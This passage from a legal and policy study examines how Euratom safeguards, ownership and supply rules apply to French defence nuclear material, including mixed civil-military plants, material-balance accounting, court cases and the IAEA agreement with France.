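Suppose the French government wants one kilogram of uranium enriched to 90 per cent for a warhead. If the enrichment plant leaves about 0.25 per cent uranium-235 in its waste, the plant needs roughly 200 kilograms of natural uranium. The government intends this uranium for the warhead from the start, and the supplier attaches no peaceful-use obligation. The table shows how the exemption works over time under the wording of Article 84 alone, without the regulation or the Court's later rulings.

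| Stage | Safeguards | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium arrives from outside the Community | Apply | A military purpose is not enough, and nobody has begun special processing |
| A plant converts the uranium to gas and enriches it to 4 per cent | Probably apply | Fuel for power stations goes through the same steps |
| The plant continues to 90 per cent | Unclear | The treaty does not fix the point at which enrichment becomes special processing |
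| A workshop turns the uranium into metal and shapes a weapon part | Do not apply | This is special processing for defence |
| The finished part waits at the workshop or travels to a base | Unclear | Processing has ended, but the part has not reached a military establishment |
| The warhead is at a base under an operational plan | Do not apply | The uranium meets the storage condition |
| Technicians dismantle the retired warhead | Unclear | The answer depends on what the government intends to do with the uranium |
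| A civil plant dilutes the uranium for reactor fuel | Apply | The uranium no longer has a defence purpose |

Euratom's import rules reflect how little natural uranium matters for a weapon. Importers must notify the Commission in advance only if a consignment, or their total imports from one country over 12 months, exceeds one "effective kilogram". For enriched uranium, this unit is the weight multiplied by the square of the enrichment, so the finished kilogram, enriched to 90%, counts as 0.81 effective kilograms (1 × 0.9²). For natural uranium, the weight is multiplied by 0.0001, so the 200 kilograms count as 0.02. The importer would still report them in its monthly accounts.

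The uranium stays under safeguards when it is sent to another company for enrichment. Article 75 lifts the supply rules for such processing contracts but keeps the material under inspection. The enrichment plant also produces about 199 kilograms of depleted uranium, which remains under safeguards because it is not part of the weapon.

The most important question is when enrichment becomes special processing. A defence ministry could argue that it begins at the first centrifuge if the plant is working on a weapons order. On a narrower reading, it begins only when the plant does something that civil customers do not need. Even enrichment to 90 per cent would not necessarily meet that test, because some research reactors use uranium enriched to about that level.

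The narrower reading fits the text better. The exemption already requires a defence purpose, so the word "specially" would add little if that purpose alone made ordinary enrichment special. But most of the enrichment work needed for weapons uranium is done by the time the uranium is enriched to 4 per cent, so the narrower reading would let the Commission watch most of the production, which France had fought to avoid.

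The gap in the exemption between the workshop and the base is probably a drafting accident. Under a literal reading of the text, safeguards would return once the part was finished and lapse again when it reached the base. The negotiators are unlikely to have wanted inspectors to board a convoy carrying weapon parts, and a court would probably treat the exemption as continuous.

When uranium leaves a civil plant for the weapons workshop, the operator has to record it. New reporting forms, which apply from 16 October 2028, use the code SN for a "shipment to non-safeguarded activity". The entry gives the date and the weights of the uranium and its fissile isotopes. The Commission learns how much uranium has left but not what the workshop does with it. For material that France may later assign to defence, the Commission and France can also agree that inspectors see specific records instead of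 the ordinary shipping documents.

This resembles the arrangement Bourgès-Maunoury wanted in 1956, when he was willing to declare quantities but not to let inspectors watch the processing. But the regulation requires less than he offered. If France assigns the uranium to defence when it arrives, the regulation stops applying at once, and the later stages may never appear in the Commission's accounts.

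### Who decides that special processing has begun

Article 84 does not name anyone to make this decision. In practice the state makes it, because the government and its contractors know what is happening in the workshop. The regulation confirms this by leaving it to France to assign material to defence. The Commission has a formal say only over material and plants "liable to be assigned", where it and France agree how far the rules apply. That agreement may not prevent inspectors from checking civil material.

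The Commission could challenge a French decision by asking to inspect the uranium. If France refused, the Commission could apply to the President of the Court for an inspection order, and the President would have three days to decide. Inspectors have access only to people and places that deal with material "subject to the safeguards", so the President would first have to decide whether the uranium was exempt. The facts needed to settle that might be inside the closed workshop.

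Under Article 82, the Commission could instead set France a deadline and then take the case to the Court. That would allow more time for argument, but the Commission would still need evidence of an infringement. Its best evidence would probably come from the civil side, such as a shipment that the operator had recorded as civil but never reached a civil plant.

The treaty's definitions in Articles 196 and 197 do not cover "defence requirements", "specially processed", "operational plan" or "military establishment". This matters for nuclear submarine fuel, which meets a defence requirement although it is not part of a weapon. Making the fuel may well count as special processing, but once it is aboard, the exemption depends on whether a submarine on patrol is a military establishment. The English text alone cannot settle this, because the original Dutch, French, German and Italian versions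 are equally authentic.

The member governments could clarify how safeguards apply to such cases. Article 85 lets the Council adapt the procedures by a unanimous vote, which gives France a veto. The article covers only procedures, so it may not allow the Council to change the exemption. Södersten reports that the Council has never used Article 85.

### Material that returns to civil use

It is difficult to decide when safeguards apply to a dismantled weapon because Article 84 describes only material going into weapons. If the government plans to put the uranium into a new warhead, dismantling the old one can reasonably count as processing for defence. If it plans to sell the uranium as reactor fuel, the defence purpose ends with that decision. On a literal reading, safeguards would then apply while the uranium was still in the shape of a weapon part, inside a military building. But France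 could argue that the limit on the Commission's powers in Article 84's second paragraph allows it to keep inspectors away until a workshop has melted the part down.

The government can also put off the decision by keeping the uranium in a military store for decades in case it needs another warhead. If no operational plan covers that reserve, the storage condition is not met and safeguards should apply again. But operational plans are secret, and the Commission has no obvious way to find out whether one exists.

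Chapter 7 does not require a state to return surplus material, and it sets no deadline for doing so. The regulation only provides a way to record the material's arrival. Under the new forms, the civil plant would enter the uranium with the code RN, for "receipt from non-safeguarded activity". The rules do not require the amount returned to match the amount that left.

The plant could make ordinary reactor fuel by mixing the kilogram with about 26 kilograms of natural uranium. This would give roughly 27 kilograms of uranium enriched to 4 per cent, which the operator would report, count and open to inspection like any other fuel. Chapter 7 would not stop the government from assigning this uranium to defence again.

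## What the Community owns and what it does not

Article 86 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* ties ownership to safeguards, so the Community loses its title to enriched uranium when the uranium leaves safeguards for use in a warhead. This happens without a signed transfer, and if it is unclear when special processing began, ownership is unclear too.

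The European Parliament working paper *The European Parliament and the Euratom Treaty* (2002) raises another possible reading, in which the ownership chapter arguably covers the plutonium in French warheads too, because only the safeguards chapter contains a military exemption. Read alone, the first sentence of Article 86 supports this, because it makes special fissile materials "the property of the Community" without any condition. But the second sentence, which mentions safeguards, would then be pointless, because the Community would already own all such materials. According to the paper, the Commission has generally not adopted this reading.

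Under Article 91, national law governs the ownership of everything the Community does not own, so French law determines who owns the uranium in a French warhead. If the uranium later returns to civil use, the Community owns it again.

According to the European Parliament paper, a nuclear-weapon State can also tell the Commission at short notice that it is redesignating some civil plutonium as military. Under the wording of Article 84, the Community should remain the owner until special processing begins. In practice, it may lose ownership as soon as the holder's government announces the change, and the treaty provides no compensation.

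### The holder's rights and the missing account

A company that holds Community-owned material has most of what normally makes property valuable. Article 87 gives it an unlimited right to use the material, and under Article 89 it keeps any gain in the material's value and bears any loss. If the price of enriched uranium doubles while a Belgian company has fuel in store, the gain goes to the company rather than the Community.

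Article 88 requires the Supply Agency to record these values in a "Special Fissile Materials Financial Account". Suppose a company makes plutonium worth €10 million and keeps it. The account would show two pairs of entries:

| Event | Community | Producer |
|---|---|---|
| The plutonium becomes Community property | Debit of €10 million | Credit of €10 million |
| The Community leaves the plutonium with the producer | Credit of €10 million | Debit of €10 million |
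| Balance | Zero | Zero |

The entries cancel out and no money moves. The account would matter only when material changed hands. If the producer passed the plutonium to a power company, the power company would owe the Community €10 million and the Community would owe the producer the same amount. The Community and the producer could each demand payment at once. If the power company then burned the plutonium, it would still owe the full sum, because the holder bears the loss.

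The ownership chapter provides no accounting entry for plutonium used in weapons. A producer that used its own plutonium this way would already have a balance of zero and owe the Community nothing.

All of this is hypothetical, because nobody ever opened the account. The Commission admitted this in reply to a question from a member of the European Parliament, explaining that it and the Council had decided against the account when they set up the Agency between 1958 and 1960. It said that no member state had since asked for the account and that its absence had caused no practical difficulty. The European Parliament paper that reprints the reply dates it to 1998, but the question's number, H-118/88, suggests 1988. The Commission's safeguards staff do keep a complete account of the quantities of material, including plutonium, but the Community kept no account of its value.

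### What the supply chapter requires

When the Supply Agency exercises its right of option on natural uranium, it acquires ownership. The Community already owns plutonium and enriched uranium, so the Agency acquires only the right to use and consume them. It can then supply them to users, store them or, with the Commission's permission, export them.

Under Article 62, special fissile materials stay in the producer's possession. The producer may use them "within the limits of his own requirements", store them if the Agency agrees, or pass them to closely connected companies for a programme that the Commission knows about. The article does not restrict "requirements" to civil ones. The CEA produced plutonium and also ran the military programme, so it could keep its own plutonium for weapons without the Agency taking it under its option.

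A user that needs material from someone else must order it through the Agency. The Agency compares orders with offers and must meet every order unless a legal or material obstacle prevents it. If supplies fall short, the Agency divides them in proportion to the orders. With 100 tonnes on offer and orders for 125, each customer would get 80 per cent of its order.

The supply chapter contains no defence exemption. Read literally, it would require the French defence ministry to buy enriched uranium through the Agency and state the intended use. Article 52 forbids the Agency to discriminate between buyers by intended use unless that use is unlawful. The Agency therefore could not put the ministry's order behind a power station's, but it could now refuse a German order for weapons uranium.

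This gave Bourgès-Maunoury the guarantee of equal supply for military needs that he had demanded in 1956. It also meant that the French government would have to tell a European agency how much material it wanted for weapons.

The drafters had planned for a shortage that did not occur. Before the treaty entered into force, West Germany made its own supply agreements with the United States and Canada, and France and Italy soon made agreements with the Americans. In May 1960, weeks before the Agency began work, new rules let buyers and sellers of natural uranium negotiate directly when supplies were plentiful. A contract then counted as the Agency's own unless the Agency objected within eight days. The European Parliament paper compares the Agency's role under these rules to that of a civil registrar and adds that the Agency never really used its right of option.

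The simplified procedure did not cover special fissile materials. But the United States was almost the only seller of enriched uranium, so the Agency had few offers to compare.

### Commission v France

France eventually stopped applying the supply chapter altogether. Article 76 allowed the Council to confirm the chapter after seven years and required new rules if it did not. By the end of 1964 the Council had done neither, and the French government considered the chapter lapsed.

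The European Court of Justice's judgment in *Case 7/71* (1971) records that the CEA then traded without telling the Agency. The CEA bought 3,555 kilograms of slightly enriched uranium from the Kahl centre in West Germany, 116 kilograms of plutonium from the Italian electricity company ENEL and more plutonium from Canada. It sold about 2,000 kilograms of uranium enriched to 4.7 per cent to Italy's nuclear research committee. It also failed to notify the Agency of a contract to process South African uranium. The Commission's supervisory department discovered the unreported deals in 1968, and the Commission took France to court in 1971.

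The French government argued that it could not break rules that no longer existed, that the other members had only ever applied them as a formality, and that no practical harm had followed. Its description of the Agency's work was largely fair, but the Court rejected its conclusion. It held that the member states had transferred powers to a Community of unlimited duration and could take them back only if the treaty expressly allowed it. The old chapter would remain in force until the Council replaced it. The rules were still binding, even if an abundant supply of uranium might make them less necessary.

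France won on one minor point. The Commission had accused it of withholding annual reports on uranium prospecting, but could not show what was missing from the reports the CEA already published.

The Court ordered France to pay costs but imposed no other penalty, and French practice changed slowly. In an internal memorandum of 1993, the Commission complained that COGEMA, the state-owned French fuel company, still did not submit its contracts to the Agency. France argued that COGEMA was not a "user" under the treaty and that enrichment was only a form of processing, which required just a notification. According to the European Parliament paper, the Commission and France reached a working arrangement in June 2000, more than 28 years after the judgment.

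### Whether defence purchases went through the Agency

The judgment in Case 7/71 does not state what the plutonium was for. The 116 kilograms from Italy might suggest a secret military purchase, since they would be enough for 14 bombs by the IAEA's planning figure, but France was also developing fast reactors, which use plutonium as fuel. The Court did not need to establish the purpose, because the duty to involve the Agency did not depend on it.

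Better evidence comes from the Commission's attempt in 1982 and 1984 to rewrite the supply chapter so that it covered only supplies for "civil and non-explosive" uses. According to the European Parliament paper, this would have put into law the common practice since Euratom began of leaving military supplies to the nuclear-weapon states. The paper cites no contracts or transaction records, so it cannot rule out an exception.

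The circumstances support the paper's account. The CEA could keep the plutonium it made. France had also built its own enrichment plant for its military programme, as the Commission told the European Court of Justice in 1971. The Agency got most of its enriched uranium through an agreement with the United States on peaceful uses, and American officials wanted to know the user and purpose of every purchase. Defence purchases therefore probably never went through the Agency, although the wording of the supply chapter required it. The Court removed this conflict in 2006 by placing military uses outside the treaty, as the European Commission (2007) reported.

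In the 1980s, the European Parliament's rapporteur, Ippolito, objected that the proposed civil limit would write discrimination into the treaty and give France and Britain a privileged market. The 1984 version also contained a security derogation. In exceptional circumstances, a state could take measures on nuclear transfers to protect its essential security interests, but it had to consult the other members, and the Court could review any misuse. The European Parliament paper suggests that some governments may have disliked the prospect of review. The Council never discussed the proposal.

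### The Court and the meaning of ownership

Community ownership had a practical effect in Ruling 1/78. The IAEA had drafted a convention setting minimum security measures to protect nuclear material from theft and sabotage during storage and transport. Belgium asked the Court whether member states could join it without the Community.

The Court ruled on 14 November 1978 that the Community and its members had to negotiate, conclude and carry out the convention together. According to the European Parliament paper, it found that the convention affected the treaty's rules on supply, safeguards, ownership and the nuclear common market. A member state therefore could not treat the plutonium on its territory as a purely national concern when it acted abroad. But ownership was only one of four grounds, so the ruling does not show that ownership alone would have been enough.

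The ruling caused some alarm in Britain, which had joined Euratom in 1973 and also had nuclear weapons. In December 1978 a British MP asked how it would affect the ownership of fissile material in Britain and the defence of nuclear sites (Hansard, 1978). A foreign office minister pointed out the same day that the convention dealt with material for peaceful purposes (separate entry, Hansard, 1978). The energy secretary, Tony Benn, insisted that the British government was still responsible for protecting nuclear material in the country, but acknowledged that the Community had to take part in any acceptance of the convention (Hansard, 1979).

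A dispute over Brazilian uranium later gave the Court an opportunity to define Community ownership. According to Nuclear Engineering International, Industrias Nucleares do Brasil, which supplies Brazil's nuclear power stations, had uranium enriched by the European company Urenco and stored it in Germany. In 1993 it agreed to lease some of it through a Swiss trader, Nuexco Exchange, which was to return an equivalent batch later. The trader went bankrupt, and the Brazilian company, a Swiss bank and a Texan electricity company all claimed the uranium.

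The Brazilian company argued that Euratom's rules had prevented ownership from passing to anyone else, because the enrichment had taken place inside the Community. It lost in the first German court and appealed. Advocate General Poiares Maduro's opinion in *Case C-123/04* (2006) sets out the eleven questions that the appeal court sent to the Court of Justice. The German judges asked, among other things, whether enrichment counts as "production" under Article 86, whether anyone can hold or transfer ordinary German title to material that the Community owns, and whether the right of use under Article 87 is itself a kind of property.

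The Court's ruling of 12 September 2006 did not answer these three questions. Its five points, listed in Times Higher Education's *Uranium enrichment comes within "processing" under Euratom Treaty* (2006), deal with other articles. The Court held that enrichment is "processing" under Article 75, and that the plant may return an equivalent batch instead of the same uranium. The Community does not own material that a plant processes for a foreign customer and then returns abroad, which is probably why the Court did not need to rule on ownership.

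The ruling weakened the Agency. The Commission had argued that all enrichment contracts should go through the Agency. The Court required only notification for contracts with foreign customers, according to Agence Europe's *Uranium enrichment contracts between EU companies and third countries not covered by* (2006). The Court accepted France's long-standing argument that enrichment was processing.

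That answer leaves unclear whether enrichment can also count as production under Article 86, which covers material that someone "produced or imported". The better reading is that a plant can produce enriched uranium by processing natural uranium, though the ruling does not settle the point. Otherwise, the Community would own enriched uranium imported from America but not uranium that a French plant enriched for a French power station, which the drafters can hardly have intended.

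### How much the title is worth

Without Article 86, which establishes Community ownership, inspectors would keep their access, because it does not depend on ownership. The Commission could still confiscate material as a sanction, because that power also covers natural uranium, which the Community does not own. The power to make holders deposit surplus plutonium would also remain, because it comes from the safeguards chapter. The Agency would keep its exclusive right to conclude contracts. France told the European Court of Justice in 1971 that the safeguards chapter could work without the supply rules, and it seems the chapter could also work without Community ownership.

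The Agency made its strongest use of its powers in the early 1990s, when cheap uranium from the former Soviet Union flooded the market. It limited how much of this uranium each company could buy, to about 25 per cent of the company's needs for natural uranium and 15 to 20 per cent for enrichment. The European Parliament paper reports that the Court firmly endorsed this policy. One dispute over it, *Kernkraftwerke Lippe-Ems v Commission*, reached the Court in 1997 and ended in 1999. The Agency's power to set these limits came from its right to conclude contracts, and much of the uranium was natural uranium that the Community had never owned.

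The Commission took a different view in Case 7/71. It described supply, supervision and ownership as the three panels of a triptych, and argued that the supply rules were an indispensable part of it. Ruling 1/78 supports this view in part, because ownership strengthened the Community's claim to a seat in international negotiations. Ownership could also matter if normal arrangements broke down, for example through theft. A buyer of stolen plutonium would have no right to use it under Article 87, because it had not properly come into their possession, and the Community could claim it as its owner.

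Britain's departure from Euratom provides evidence for both views. At the end of 2020 the Community gave up its title to special fissile materials in Britain, and ownership passed to whoever held the right of use. The terms set no price, which suggests that neither side thought the title alone was worth much. But the Community kept powers over material in Britain that companies in the remaining member states had the right to use. It could require that the material be deposited in a supervised store, make contracts to supply it to buyers in Britain or outside the Community, and exercise any other rights that came with its former ownership.

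The view that Community ownership is nominal is therefore mostly right about the day-to-day running of a power station, but less so about relations with other countries. Common ownership does nothing to prevent the making of weapons, though Monnet had wanted it to.

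## Plants that handle civil and military material

An enrichment plant or a plutonium workshop can use the same equipment for a power company and a defence ministry. The defence exemption in Article 84 applies to material, so two batches of plutonium can pass through the same equipment under different rules. Euratom's inspectors then have to account for the civil plutonium without seeing all of the military plutonium in the same plant.

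The current rules are in Article 39, the single article in Chapter VI of the safeguards regulation that the European Commission adopted in May 2025. They apply only to France, now the one nuclear-weapon State in Euratom.

### What Article 39 requires

France can assign all or part of an installation to defence. The regulation does not apply there, so the operator sends the Commission no drawings or accounts. France can therefore exempt a single workshop in a plant that otherwise works for civil customers.

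Some plants handle only defence material at certain times and only civil material at others. Their operators must declare each plant's technical design to the Commission, which then issues a decision called "particular safeguard provisions". This decision sets the measurement points, the method of counting stock, the use of seals and cameras, and the samples the operator must take, and it lists the plant's essential equipment.

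Other plants handle both kinds of material at the same time. The same duties apply to them, but "with exceptions for reasons of national security". An operator might, for example, leave a defence workshop off a drawing. The regulation does not list the exceptions or name anyone to decide whether an omission is justified.

These exceptions cover only the design declaration and the decision that the Commission bases on it. The ordinary accounting duties still apply to all civil material in both alternating and shared plants, even where an operator may leave a pipe off a drawing. However, inspectors need the drawings to judge whether the accounts are complete, since civil plutonium could leave through a pipe that isn't shown.

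| Plant in France | Design declaration | Accounts and reports for civil material |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned wholly to defence | None | None, as the plant holds no civil material |
| Alternates between civil and defence material | Required | Required |
| Handles both at once | Required, with national-security exceptions | Required |

The agreements between the Commission and France on plants and material "liable to be assigned" to defence can relax the rules but cannot remove these minimum duties for alternating and shared plants.

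Three duties do not apply anywhere in France, even at purely civil plants. Operators elsewhere in Euratom must:

- describe every building on a nuclear site, including its size, main contents and relevant earlier uses
- give 200 days' notice before they process stored waste to separate elements such as plutonium
- report each year where they have moved solidified waste that contains plutonium, highly enriched uranium or uranium-233

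The building list matters most for mixed installations. The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation on guidelines for the application of Regulation (Euratom) No 302/2005* (2005) says the list should cover buildings that could in principle hide secret nuclear work. France may lawfully do such work, so it has a reason to refuse the list. Without it, inspectors at a French plant know less about the neighbouring buildings than they would in Germany.

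The list of duties for mixed installations also seems to contain two drafting slips. One concerns operators' usual duty to report changes to a plant's design. The 2005 regulation put this duty in its article on time limits, which applied to mixed installations. The 2025 regulation moved it to a new Article 5, which Article 39 does not mention. Whether a French operator must report a change such as a new pipe may therefore depend on the Commission's decision for that plant, which can require advance notice of particular changes.

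The list also includes the article that repeals the old regulation, which places no obligations on operators, and leaves out the article on confidentiality. According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2023)793* (2023), the draft had one more article before these, so the list's numbers were correct at that stage. The drafters probably forgot to update them. Leaving out the confidentiality article should do little harm, because the Commission's own security rules protect the information anyway.

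### Changes since 1976

*Commission Regulation (Euratom) No 3227/76* (1976) already excluded plants assigned to defence in France and Britain, and had separate rules for those that alternated between civil and military use or were shared by both. *Commission Regulation (Euratom) No 302/2005 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2005) kept these rules with few changes and added the list of duties that do not apply in nuclear-weapon States.

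Under the 1976 rules, operators had to report what they intended to do with material they received and what they had done with material they shipped. Their annual stock list also had to give the intended use of every batch. The 2005 regulation dropped these entries. In its guidelines, the Commission told existing plants to declare their use of material by letter instead, as part of the plant's technical description.

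This simplification makes little difference at a power station, where all the fuel has the same use. At a mixed installation, a description of the plant's purposes does not show which batch is for which purpose. Under Article 77, inspectors check whether material has left its declared use, so the simplification probably deprived them of information at the plants where they needed it most.

France tried to narrow the 2005 regulation further while the Council was discussing it. Times Higher Education's *France's comments on proposal for application of Euratom safeguards* (2002) reproduces its demands. France wanted the text to explicitly exempt waste from defence activities and to state what limits might follow from "the mixed nature of certain waste". A tank that holds residues from both civil and military work raises the same problem as a shared production line, and the problem can last for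 decades after the line closes.

The final text did not mention defence waste. Waste that France has assigned to defence is exempt under the general rule, but the regulation gives no formula for dividing the contents of a mixed tank. France also asked the Commission to delete lists of stock items and quality-control data from the records that operators must keep, but the final text still requires both.

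The 2025 regulation made four changes to the rules for mixed installations:

- It named France alone, since Britain had left Euratom.
- It added the word "store" to the description of shared plants. The 2005 regulation had counted storage as a form of use, so this probably preserves the old coverage and does not extend it.
- It required the agreements between France and the Commission to cover plants that are being dismantled.
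- It made explicit that these agreements must leave inspectors able to check civil material.

The new regulation also added shipping documents to the records that every operator must show to inspectors. These documents could reveal where defence material came from or was going, which is why substitute records are an option in France. The Commission's memorandum attributes the changes on shipping documents and dismantling to experience with safeguards, but it does not describe that experience.

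### One kilogram unaccounted for

Calvez, Barriere and colleagues (2023), in *Euratom and IAEA Safeguards in France*, put the number of material balance areas in the country at nearly 180. The accounts for each area compare two quantities:

- The book inventory is the last measured stock, plus all recorded increases and minus all recorded decreases since then.
- The physical inventory is the stock that the operator measures or estimates at a given time.

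To find the material unaccounted for, the operator subtracts the book inventory from the physical one, so a missing quantity has a minus sign.

Suppose an area starts the year with 500 kilograms of civil plutonium, receives 120 and ships 100. At the end of the year, the operator measures 519 kilograms.

Book inventory: 500 + 120 − 100 = 520 kg

Material unaccounted for: 519 − 520 = −1 kg

The missing kilogram may be in the hands of a thief, in a pipe where the count missed it, or nowhere at all, because no scale or chemical analysis is perfect. Whether a measurement error is a good explanation depends on how accurate the plant is. If each of the four figures has a typical error of 0.2 per cent and the errors are independent, the typical error in the balance is about 1.5 kilograms:

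√(1.00² + 0.24² + 0.20² + 1.04²) ≈ 1.5 kg

About half of all balances would then show a gap of at least one kilogram even if nothing had gone missing. With a typical error of 0.05 per cent, the error in the balance falls to about 0.4 kilograms, and a gap of a kilogram or more would occur by chance less than once in a hundred balances. The Commission's guidelines therefore refer operators, including those of older plants, to international target values for measurement quality.

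After the count, the operator corrects the book inventory to 519 kilograms, and the next year starts from that figure. A loss of one kilogram a year would look small in every annual balance, but after eight years it would reach 8 kilograms, the IAEA's planning figure for a bomb. Inspectors therefore have to look at the gaps over several years, because a steady loss adds up while random errors tend to cancel out.

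Now suppose that the same line also processes defence plutonium, and that the operator does not tell the Commission how much. Article 39 allows this. At the end of the year, some of the plutonium in the pipes and glove boxes may be military. (A glove box is a sealed container in which workers handle plutonium through built-in gloves.) If the count covers all plutonium in the area, the gap depends on four quantities:

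gap = defence plutonium in − defence plutonium out − civil plutonium removed by another route + measurement error

The first two are zero unless the plant has a defence stream, in which case the inspectors do not know their values and very different events can produce the same result. The table assumes perfect measurements and a civil book inventory of 520 kilograms.

| What happened | Defence plutonium in | Defence plutonium out | Civil plutonium removed by another route | Plutonium measured | Gap |
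|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence work, and 1 kg of civil plutonium disappears | 0 kg | 0 kg | 1 kg | 519 kg | −1 kg |
| 1 kg of civil plutonium leaves with the defence product | 40 kg | 41 kg | 0 kg | 519 kg | −1 kg |
| 2 kg of defence plutonium stays behind and hides part of a civil loss | 40 kg | 38 kg | 3 kg | 519 kg | −1 kg |
| 1 kg of defence plutonium stays behind and hides the whole civil loss | 40 kg | 39 kg | 1 kg | 520 kg | 0 kg |

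The last row is the most troubling because the accounts balance even though a kilogram of civil plutonium is gone. Better scales would not reveal the loss, because the missing information is about the defence stream.

The inspectors could correct the balance using only the difference between the amount of defence plutonium that entered the plant and the amount that left. In the last row, France could tell them that one kilogram had stayed behind, and they would know that a kilogram of civil plutonium was missing. They would not learn whether the plant had processed 40 or 400 kilograms for weapons. But they would have to take France's word for the difference unless they could also check the measurements behind it.

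### How inspectors can separate the two streams

The problem is simpler in plants that alternate between civil and defence work. If the operator empties the line before each switch and inspectors verify that it is empty, no defence plutonium remains to distort the civil balance. However, emptying a plutonium line completely is difficult because powder and liquid cling to the equipment. The regulation sets no standard for how clean the line must be. The Commission can set one in its decision for the plant, which it must send to the operator and the French government but need not publish.

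In a shared plant, inspectors can set the boundaries of a balance area to keep defence material out of as much of the civil process as possible. Seals can show whether anyone has opened a civil container, and cameras can record movements between areas. Energethique's *Fiche BA 06 Controle matieres nucleaires*, a French briefing on the control of nuclear material, describes cameras and seals as the most common form of Euratom control at civil plants. It adds that France's military activities should not lead to easier treatment for its civil plants, since that would distort competition.

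Chemical and isotopic analysis can also help distinguish civil from military material. Weapons plutonium usually contains less plutonium-240 than plutonium from power-station fuel, so a sample's composition can suggest its origin. This works poorly once the two have been mixed, and a government may keep the composition of its weapons plutonium secret. Under the 2025 regulation, operators report the isotopic composition of plutonium only if the Commission's decision for the plant provides for it.

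Inspectors have an easier task when military material enters civil use at a single point, because they can count it on arrival and follow it from then on without knowing anything about the weapons programme that made it. On 8 October 2004, for example, 110 kilograms of plutonium of military origin arrived from the United States at the Cadarache site of the French fuel company COGEMA. The European Commission (2004) announced that its inspectors had been present.

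The best public description of inspection inside large French plants is in the European Commission's *Euratoms sikkerhedskontrols virksomhed i 2002* (2003), the Danish text of its annual safeguards report. Inspectors often visited the La Hague reprocessing plants, and automatic instruments monitored the flow of material between visits. Scientists from the Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a laboratory on the site, so the inspectors did not have to rely on the operator's analyses. The inspectors checked every flow of plutonium into and out of the plants but no longer routinely checked the uranium output.

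Even such close control leaves room for error. La Hague's two plants and the British THORP plant could together process more than 3,000 tonnes of spent fuel a year, containing over 20 tonnes of plutonium. An error of 0.1 per cent in accounting for that plutonium would be about 20 kilograms.

These methods come from civil work, and there is little public information on how the Commission adapts them to a shared line. Its 2005 guidelines skip Chapter VI of the regulation, which covers nuclear-weapon States, possibly because they generally left out rules that had not changed. The guidelines confirm that especially sensitive design information stays at the plant under a safeguards seal. Inspectors can then check that nobody has altered the drawings, and the Commission does not have to keep copies in Luxembourg.

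In the 2022 review that led to the new regulation, the Commission consulted operators and national authorities but not the public, citing the sensitivity of safeguards information as one reason.

French officials are closely involved in the inspections. *Inspections*, part of the French technical reference work Techniques de l'Ingénieur, explains that a planned inspection begins with a notice to France, and that France is formally the party inspected even when the inspection takes place at a company's plant. Notice is convenient for everyone, but at a mixed installation it may also give the operator time to move defence material out of sight.

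The French government's *Decret 2011 607 CTE* (2011) made a Euratom Technical Committee under the prime minister responsible for monitoring these inspections. The committee consists of experts from the CEA, which runs both civil laboratories and the weapons programme. These experts are well placed to protect military secrets without obstructing civil inspections, but they also follow the Commission's questions about the CEA's own plants.

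### Unexplained gaps at La Hague and Cadarache

The public disputes about French plants concern late results, waste and gaps in the accounts of civil material. No published report describes a dispute over how to separate defence material from civil material in a working line. Still, the gaps show how much inspectors depend on seeing the whole process.

In 2002, inspectors found a gap in the uranium balance at UP3, one of the La Hague plants, and a gap of similar size but opposite sign at its neighbour, UP2-800. The Commission attributed both to the regular transfer of liquid uranium solution from UP2-800 to UP3, although COGEMA had not finished investigating the cause. If one plant ships slightly more than it records and the other relies on the same figure, the first will seem to have lost uranium and the second to have gained it. The inspectors could match the two gaps because they had the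 accounts of both plants, whereas if one plant had been military, they would have seen only one gap and had nothing to match it with.

The same report describes a more serious problem at COGEMA's plant in Cadarache, where the annual check found an "unacceptable" gap in the plutonium accounts. The company suggested possible causes, revised its accounting procedures and began remeasuring its stock. The Commission did not invoke theft or weapons to explain the gap, and it concluded that the 2002 checks had found no evidence of misuse anywhere in the Community. It did not give the size of the gap, so outsiders cannot easily judge that conclusion.

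The European Parliament's *Euratom Safeguards Office. Report 1999-2000* (2002) records that members had already asked, in a resolution of July 2002, for better explanations of discrepancies and for smaller margins of error in the figures for material unaccounted for.

In 2009, workers dismantling a workshop at Cadarache that had made plutonium fuel from 1964 to 2004 found that much more plutonium had collected inside the equipment than the CEA had estimated. The CEA had believed that about 8 kilograms remained, but according to the International Business Times, workers had already recovered about 22 kilograms and the total could be close to 39. The CEA had known about the problem since June but told the French nuclear safety authority only in October.

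ITER's *CEA*, a notice from the international fusion project at Cadarache, explains that the workshop had mixed and pressed powders in a chain of 450 glove boxes. Some of the powder had settled inside them over the forty years in which the workshop produced 350 tonnes of fuel. The difference between the first estimate and the possible total is about 31 kilograms, almost four times the amount that the IAEA assumes, for planning purposes, is needed for a bomb.

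WISE, an anti-nuclear campaign group, argued that nobody could now be sure how much plutonium might have been stolen. WISE was right that the old estimate could not have ruled out theft, although the discovery itself does not point to theft, since workers found more plutonium than expected. The safety authority also criticised the operator for failing to notice the build-up while the workshop was running.

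The trapped powder may also explain part of the gap that inspectors found at Cadarache in 2002, although the published accounts do not establish a link or mention defence material in the workshop. If defence plutonium had passed through the same glove boxes, weighing the recovered powder would not have shown how much of it was civil.

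## International inspection and supplier conditions in France

The IAEA inspects some French civil nuclear material under an agreement with France and Euratom, and some supplier countries sell nuclear material to Europe only on the promise that nobody will use it in weapons. Either control could in principle restrict France more than the Euratom Treaty, which lets France move civil material into its weapons programme.

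### The French offer to the IAEA

France signed the agreement on 27 July 1978, while still outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the agreement entered into force on 12 September 1981. It is usually called INFCIRC/290, after the number of the circular that contains the IAEA's *Texte de l’Accord conclu le 27 juillet 1978 entre la France* (1981). In the preamble, the parties acknowledge that the agreement cannot have the same purpose as those with non-nuclear-weapon States. France offered to accept inspection to encourage other countries to do the same, and the parties agreed that the IAEA should spend no more on the agreement than this limited purpose required.

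The IAEA regularly inspects a French plant only if France has listed it and the IAEA has selected it. France first designates the civil material it is willing to place under the agreement, then lists the installations, or parts of installations, that hold this material. The IAEA selects which of these to inspect and can change its selection over time. Euratom still sends accounts and design information to the IAEA for listed plants that are not selected, but the agreement does not require this for plants that France leaves off the list.

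The IAEA relies heavily on Euratom's work. Euratom collects the operators' reports, checks them and passes them to the IAEA. IAEA inspectors attend some of Euratom's inspections and can do much of their job by watching Euratom's staff, although they may also take their own measurements. On routine visits, IAEA inspectors can go only to agreed points. They normally give at least 24 hours' notice at plutonium plants, but may make some visits unannounced. France and the Community must both approve each IAEA inspector.

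### How France can withdraw material

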